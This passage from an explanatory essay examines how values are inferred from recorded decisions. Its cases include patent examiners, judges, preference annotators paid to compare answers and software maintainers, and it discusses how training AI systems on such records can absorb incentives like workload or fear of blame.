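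Small changes to this step can have large effects. With millions of observations, the estimate of the typical senior examiner's motivation appears accurate to within about 1%, judging by its standard error. But when Matcham and Schankerman replaced each examiner's smallest granted distance with the fifth percentile of that examiner's granted distances, to allow for measurement error, the estimate fell by almost half, while the estimate for the typical junior barely changed. Juniors remained more motivated than seniors in every version they tried, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

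*Who Gets a Patent?* (Hong, 2026) models the same office and attributes small firms' lower success in obtaining patents mainly to examiners judging their applications more strictly on novelty. Matcham and Schankerman's model has one threshold for all applicants in a technology area. If examiners in fact hold small firms to a higher standard, fitting that model would attribute the extra rejections to something else, possibly to examiners' greater devotion to the mission.

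An examiner who applied the legal standard perfectly might still not serve the public. A patent benefits society if the inventor needed the prospect of it to develop the idea, but a valuable invention may not have needed one, as Schankerman illustrates with Amazon's patent on one-click shopping. The 2023 version of *Screening Property Rights for Innovation* estimates the yearly social cost of patent screening at $25.5 billion, and a later abstract puts it at $24.7 billion. The method and both estimates assume that the patent office's threshold is the best one for society, though Matcham and Schankerman note that it is conventionally considered too low.

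Defenders of structural models can reply that every method in this field needs assumptions, and that these are at least explicit. A critic can see that the model makes search errors depend on θ, change the formula and estimate the model again. Training an imitator on the same decisions also assumes they are a guide to good examination, but nobody has to write that assumption down.

Some of the assumptions can also be tested. Matcham and Schankerman found that examiners reject claims more often when the text is close to an earlier patent, which supports their measure of distance. Their model also reproduced features of the record that they had not used to fit it, such as average first-round rejection rates at different grades. These checks make the model as a whole more credible, but they can't confirm that it separates values from incentives correctly.

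Predicting behaviour after a change in incentives would be a harder test. An analyst could estimate the Kansas model without the final terms of judges who had decided to retire, then check whether it predicts their sentences in those terms, when they no longer faced re-election. For examiners, the analyst could fit the model to the years before a change in the credit schedule and predict grant rates afterwards. If the estimate of θ included too much of the credits' influence, the predicted response would be too small.

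## Stated values and AI systems trained on recorded choices

A developer can ask people what they want and give an AI system the answer as a written instruction, instead of inferring their values from decisions. Economists call the values people report "stated preferences" and those inferred from choices "revealed preferences". The threshold inferred from the exposed judge's files is 0.20, but the judge would say 0.30 if answering frankly.

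### Choices against written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions and recorded choices as ways of guiding an AI agent, in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time, received the participant's first 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. The study measured alignment by the match rate, the share of the new choices that an agent predicted correctly. The agents' picks could determine participants' bonuses, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

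| What the agent received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the participant's choices | 73% |
| The participant's choices | 74% |

The gap of three percentage points between choices and instructions is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. Instructions written by the AI did about as well as the choices, so the main difficulty seems to be that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Participants also struggled to tell which agent would serve them better. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly different from guessing.

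Choices had the largest advantage over instructions among people who departed from the standard theory of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so the theory predicts no switch. An agent that sees the person's choices can pick up such habits more easily than one that reads their instructions. But the person might consider the switch a mistake and not want an agent to repeat it.

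Scoring an agent by its match rate assumes that people's later choices show what they truly want. That is fairly reasonable for lotteries, where no employer rewards anyone for picking one over the other. In a court, the same fear of blame would affect both the earlier and later decisions. Suppose 15 of the exposed judge's next 100 defendants have risks between 0.20 and 0.30. An agent that copied the judge's files would match all 100 decisions, while an agent told to use 0.30 would match only 85, even though the judge wants 0.30. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge. One of their examples is present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight.

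Social desirability bias affects what people say they value. A judge might name a high threshold to impress researchers and a low one to impress voters. Incentives can also affect statements, as when bonuses made Indian loan officers rate applicants' risk more favourably. A confidential survey would reduce the pressure to please an audience, but people also forget some of what they care about until a real case reminds them. A traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight may get one with an extremely long layover because they didn't think to rule that out.

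Because statements and choices go wrong in different ways, a developer could look for cases where they conflict and ask the decision-maker about them. In the experiment, the two Claude agents made different predictions for 25% of the questions. If nobody resolves such conflicts, the result depends on which model the developer uses. When given both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of its conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them in 49%.

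### Where a maintainer's workload would appear

Some of what people value may be hard to state. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much of people's real judgements a list of criteria can reproduce. It covers 42 tasks, including verdicts by gatekeepers such as software maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into a project's code.

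The researchers predicted each verdict in three ways. The verifiable part is what computer programs can check, such as whether a change breaks any tests. The articulable part is what written criteria add when a language model scores each proposal against them. The tacit part is the further improvement from a model that also trains directly on the text of proposals and their verdicts. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that this last part is human tacit knowledge, since they define it only as what the criteria miss.

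For merges, the AUC (the chance of ranking a random merged change above a random rejected one) was 0.550 with the checks alone, 0.638 with the written criteria and 0.692 with the full model. The last figure is provisional because that model did not follow the study's standard training recipe. Guessing scores 0.5, so the full model beats it by 0.192. The checks account for 26% of that gain, the written criteria for 46% and the tacit part for 28%.

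A maintainer's workload could affect any of these figures. Overworked maintainers have good reason to prefer small changes they can review quickly, and "single-purpose, reviewable change" is one of the strongest written criteria, so part of what looks like a standard of quality may be a response to lack of time. Busy maintainers may also avoid proposals whose wording suggests they will lead to a long argument. If nobody has listed that as a criterion, the full model could still learn it from the text, and it would count as tacit. If a proposal fails because it arrived during a holiday, and nothing in the text hints at this, none of the models can predict the verdict and the holiday's effect counts as noise.

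Spangher and colleagues accept that a merge reflects the maintainer's priorities and timing as well as the change itself. In their data, a project's merge rate predicted verdicts with an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for the checks and criteria together. Merge rates might differ because some projects have higher standards, or because some have too few maintainers.

The study tries to remove features it considers spurious, such as the time of day when someone posted a text. But it acknowledges that statistics can't settle which features are illegitimate, because that depends on what the verdict ought to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about inferring a person's reward. For readers' votes on short stories, timing information predicted success better than the full model did, and accounting for it shrank the tacit part by 30% to 62%, depending on the method.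 This test used votes from online communities, not merges, so timing might explain some of the maintainers' 28%.

Another test was meant to check whether the full model had merely learned particular people's tastes. On a mathematics website where users offer rewards for good answers, the tacit part was about the same size for people whose earlier awards were in the training data as for people new to the model. This makes personal taste an unlikely explanation, but a shared incentive would carry over to new people just as well as a shared standard would.

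Writing more rules doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Peer review among the inspectors reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Paying people to compare answers

Developers of language models also create their own records of human decisions. They pay annotators to read two answers to the same question and choose the better one, then train the model to give the kind of answer annotators prefer. If annotators earn the same however carefully they choose, they have a reason to hurry.

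Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model this by assuming that an annotator considers a share η of the comparisons carefully and decides the rest by coin flip. If a share p of people would prefer answer A on reflection, the annotator chooses A with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

With p at 80% and η at 0.6, that is 68%. Most reward models use a version of the softmax rule, in which the log-odds of a choice give the difference in reward. They would learn a difference of 0.75 between the two answers when the true difference is 1.39. This kind of carelessness makes every learned preference weaker without reversing any. Real carelessness could do worse if it depends on the case, for example if tired annotators choose the longer answer without reading either. The model excludes this because η is the same for every comparison.

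The usual way to check an annotator's care is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. But sensible people often disagree about which answer is better, so a mismatch is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose the annotator and the expert each choose the more popular answer 75% of the time. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert in 62.5% of cases, and one with an η of 0.8 agrees in 60%. An expert would have to check many comparisons to detect that difference. On three of four real datasets, Liu and colleagues found that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator. A company that can pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

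One proposal is to ask annotators some questions twice. If a fully careful annotator gives the same answer to 95% of the repeated questions, one with an η of 0.8 does so for 86%. This gap is much easier to detect, and the check doesn't penalise people for having unusual preferences.

The company can then base pay on the results. A binary contract pays a bonus if the share of consistent answers passes a set mark, while a linear contract pays more as the share rises. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal case in which the company sees exactly how careful the annotator is. If the company checks four times as many answers, its shortfall from the ideal drops to about a quarter of its previous size under the linear contract, but only to a little under half under the binary one. They prove that no other form of contract reduces the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one. These results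 are derived from a model of annotators, and real annotators may respond to pay differently.

A bonus for consistency could also create a new incentive artifact. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading anything, and could earn more than a careful annotator who sometimes has second thoughts. Test questions with known answers, which companies already use for other kinds of labelling, would catch some of these annotators, but they work best where one answer is plainly wrong. If the company writes test questions about matters of taste, annotators have a reason to guess what the company prefers instead of reporting what they think, and the labels will drift from the annotators' values towards the company's.

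### Removing disturbances from an expert's actions

If the disturbance in a record is more like the weather than like a bonus, instrumental variables can remove it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a pilot who flies a small drone in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone off course, and it also alters the heading that the record shows. Suppose the pilot always steers back by half the distance from the intended line, so that

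position = earlier position + wind

recorded correction = −0.5 × position + wind.

If the earlier position and the wind vary equally and independently, ordinary regression of the correction on the current position gives a slope of zero. A system trained on the record would model the pilot as never steering back. Using the earlier position as an instrument corrects this, because it affects the drone's current position but is unrelated to the new gust. An analyst predicts the current position from the earlier one, then relates the recorded corrections to those predictions. The wind averages out, giving the correct slope of −0.5. In simulated control tasks, two algorithms based on this idea compared favourably with ordinary imitation.

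The method works because the pilot never chose the wind's contribution. An incentive acts through the decision-maker's own choice. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate the two kinds of influence with

action = π(s, o) + e.

Here s is the recorded situation, o is something the expert sees but the record omits, e is noise that the expert doesn't see, and π is the expert's rule. In the airline pricing example, o includes seasonal patterns and e is the fluctuating cost of running flights. The instrument removes e. The algorithm keeps the influence of o and estimates o from earlier events to copy the expert more closely. If the pricing staff had a bonus for revenue at the end of each quarter, the approaching deadline would be part of o, and the system would learn to respond to it.

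The method does not treat a bonus as a less legitimate influence on decisions than the season. An incentive that depends on recorded facts, such as a judge's fear of headlines about defendants with an old sex offence, is also part of π, the expert's rule. Even an incentive that shifts every action by the same amount is part of π, because Shao and colleagues define noise as averaging zero and count any constant shift as part of the rule.

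The noise must also fade, so that events far enough back are unrelated to it. If it persists through the whole record, as a pay scheme or fear of the press might, an analyst can't distinguish it from what the expert intended. In bail courts, one defendant's file also doesn't help predict the next one's, so earlier cases are useless as instruments. To remove an incentive's effect from the record, an analyst needs something that changes the incentive but not the person's values, such as the date of an election.

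### Adding the trade-off after training

A developer who has obtained a trade-off from a statute, a survey or the judge's own statement must decide where to put it. Engineers often build it into training by penalising the worse error more heavily. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this on chest X-rays, with missed pneumonia counting as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one set of models with these weights and another without them, then adjusted the second set's predictions. If q is the predicted chance of pneumonia, the adjusted score is

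99q/(99q + 1 − q).

A score above one half means that the system should report pneumonia, which happens when q exceeds 1%.

The researchers judged both sets by the weighted penalty, which only the first set had trained on. The set trained with the weights averaged 0.805 and the set trained without them averaged 0.749, where lower is better. The worst of the five runs without the weights beat the best of the five with them. Training without weights also gave a lower average penalty under three other weightings by chest condition, under a weighting by how rare each condition was, and in two tests on everyday images. It had a smaller effect on final decisions, raising a score for correct classifications (higher is better) from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but not changing it for two of the other conditions.

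Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things that training rewards: choosing an answer and learning to tell cases apart. Under the 99-to-1 weights, a model should give a score of 0.92 to an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 to one with a 50% chance. The scores are so close that the model gains little by learning to distinguish the two X-rays. The weights therefore encourage the right choice but weaken the reward for learning. At extreme probabilities, the weights strengthen that reward, so weighted training might do better on problems where a model can easily become almost certain.

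Keeping the trade-off out of training also lets a court adjust it later. If a model predicts only the risk of misconduct, officials can change the threshold from 0.20 to 0.30 without retraining the model, and the public can see the threshold and argue about it. This isn't possible with a system that imitates the exposed judge, because it has no explicit threshold.

The separation is only as reliable as the predictions. If blame has distorted the risk estimates through the way a developer filled in missing outcomes, a new threshold can't correct them.

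Merges and paid comparisons pose a harder problem because the verdict is the only outcome in the record. Instead of predicting merge decisions, a software project could predict whether a change will later cause a fault, and decide separately how much risk a useful feature justifies. But that would discard anything the maintainers valued that nobody managed to put into words, along with any unspoken incentives.
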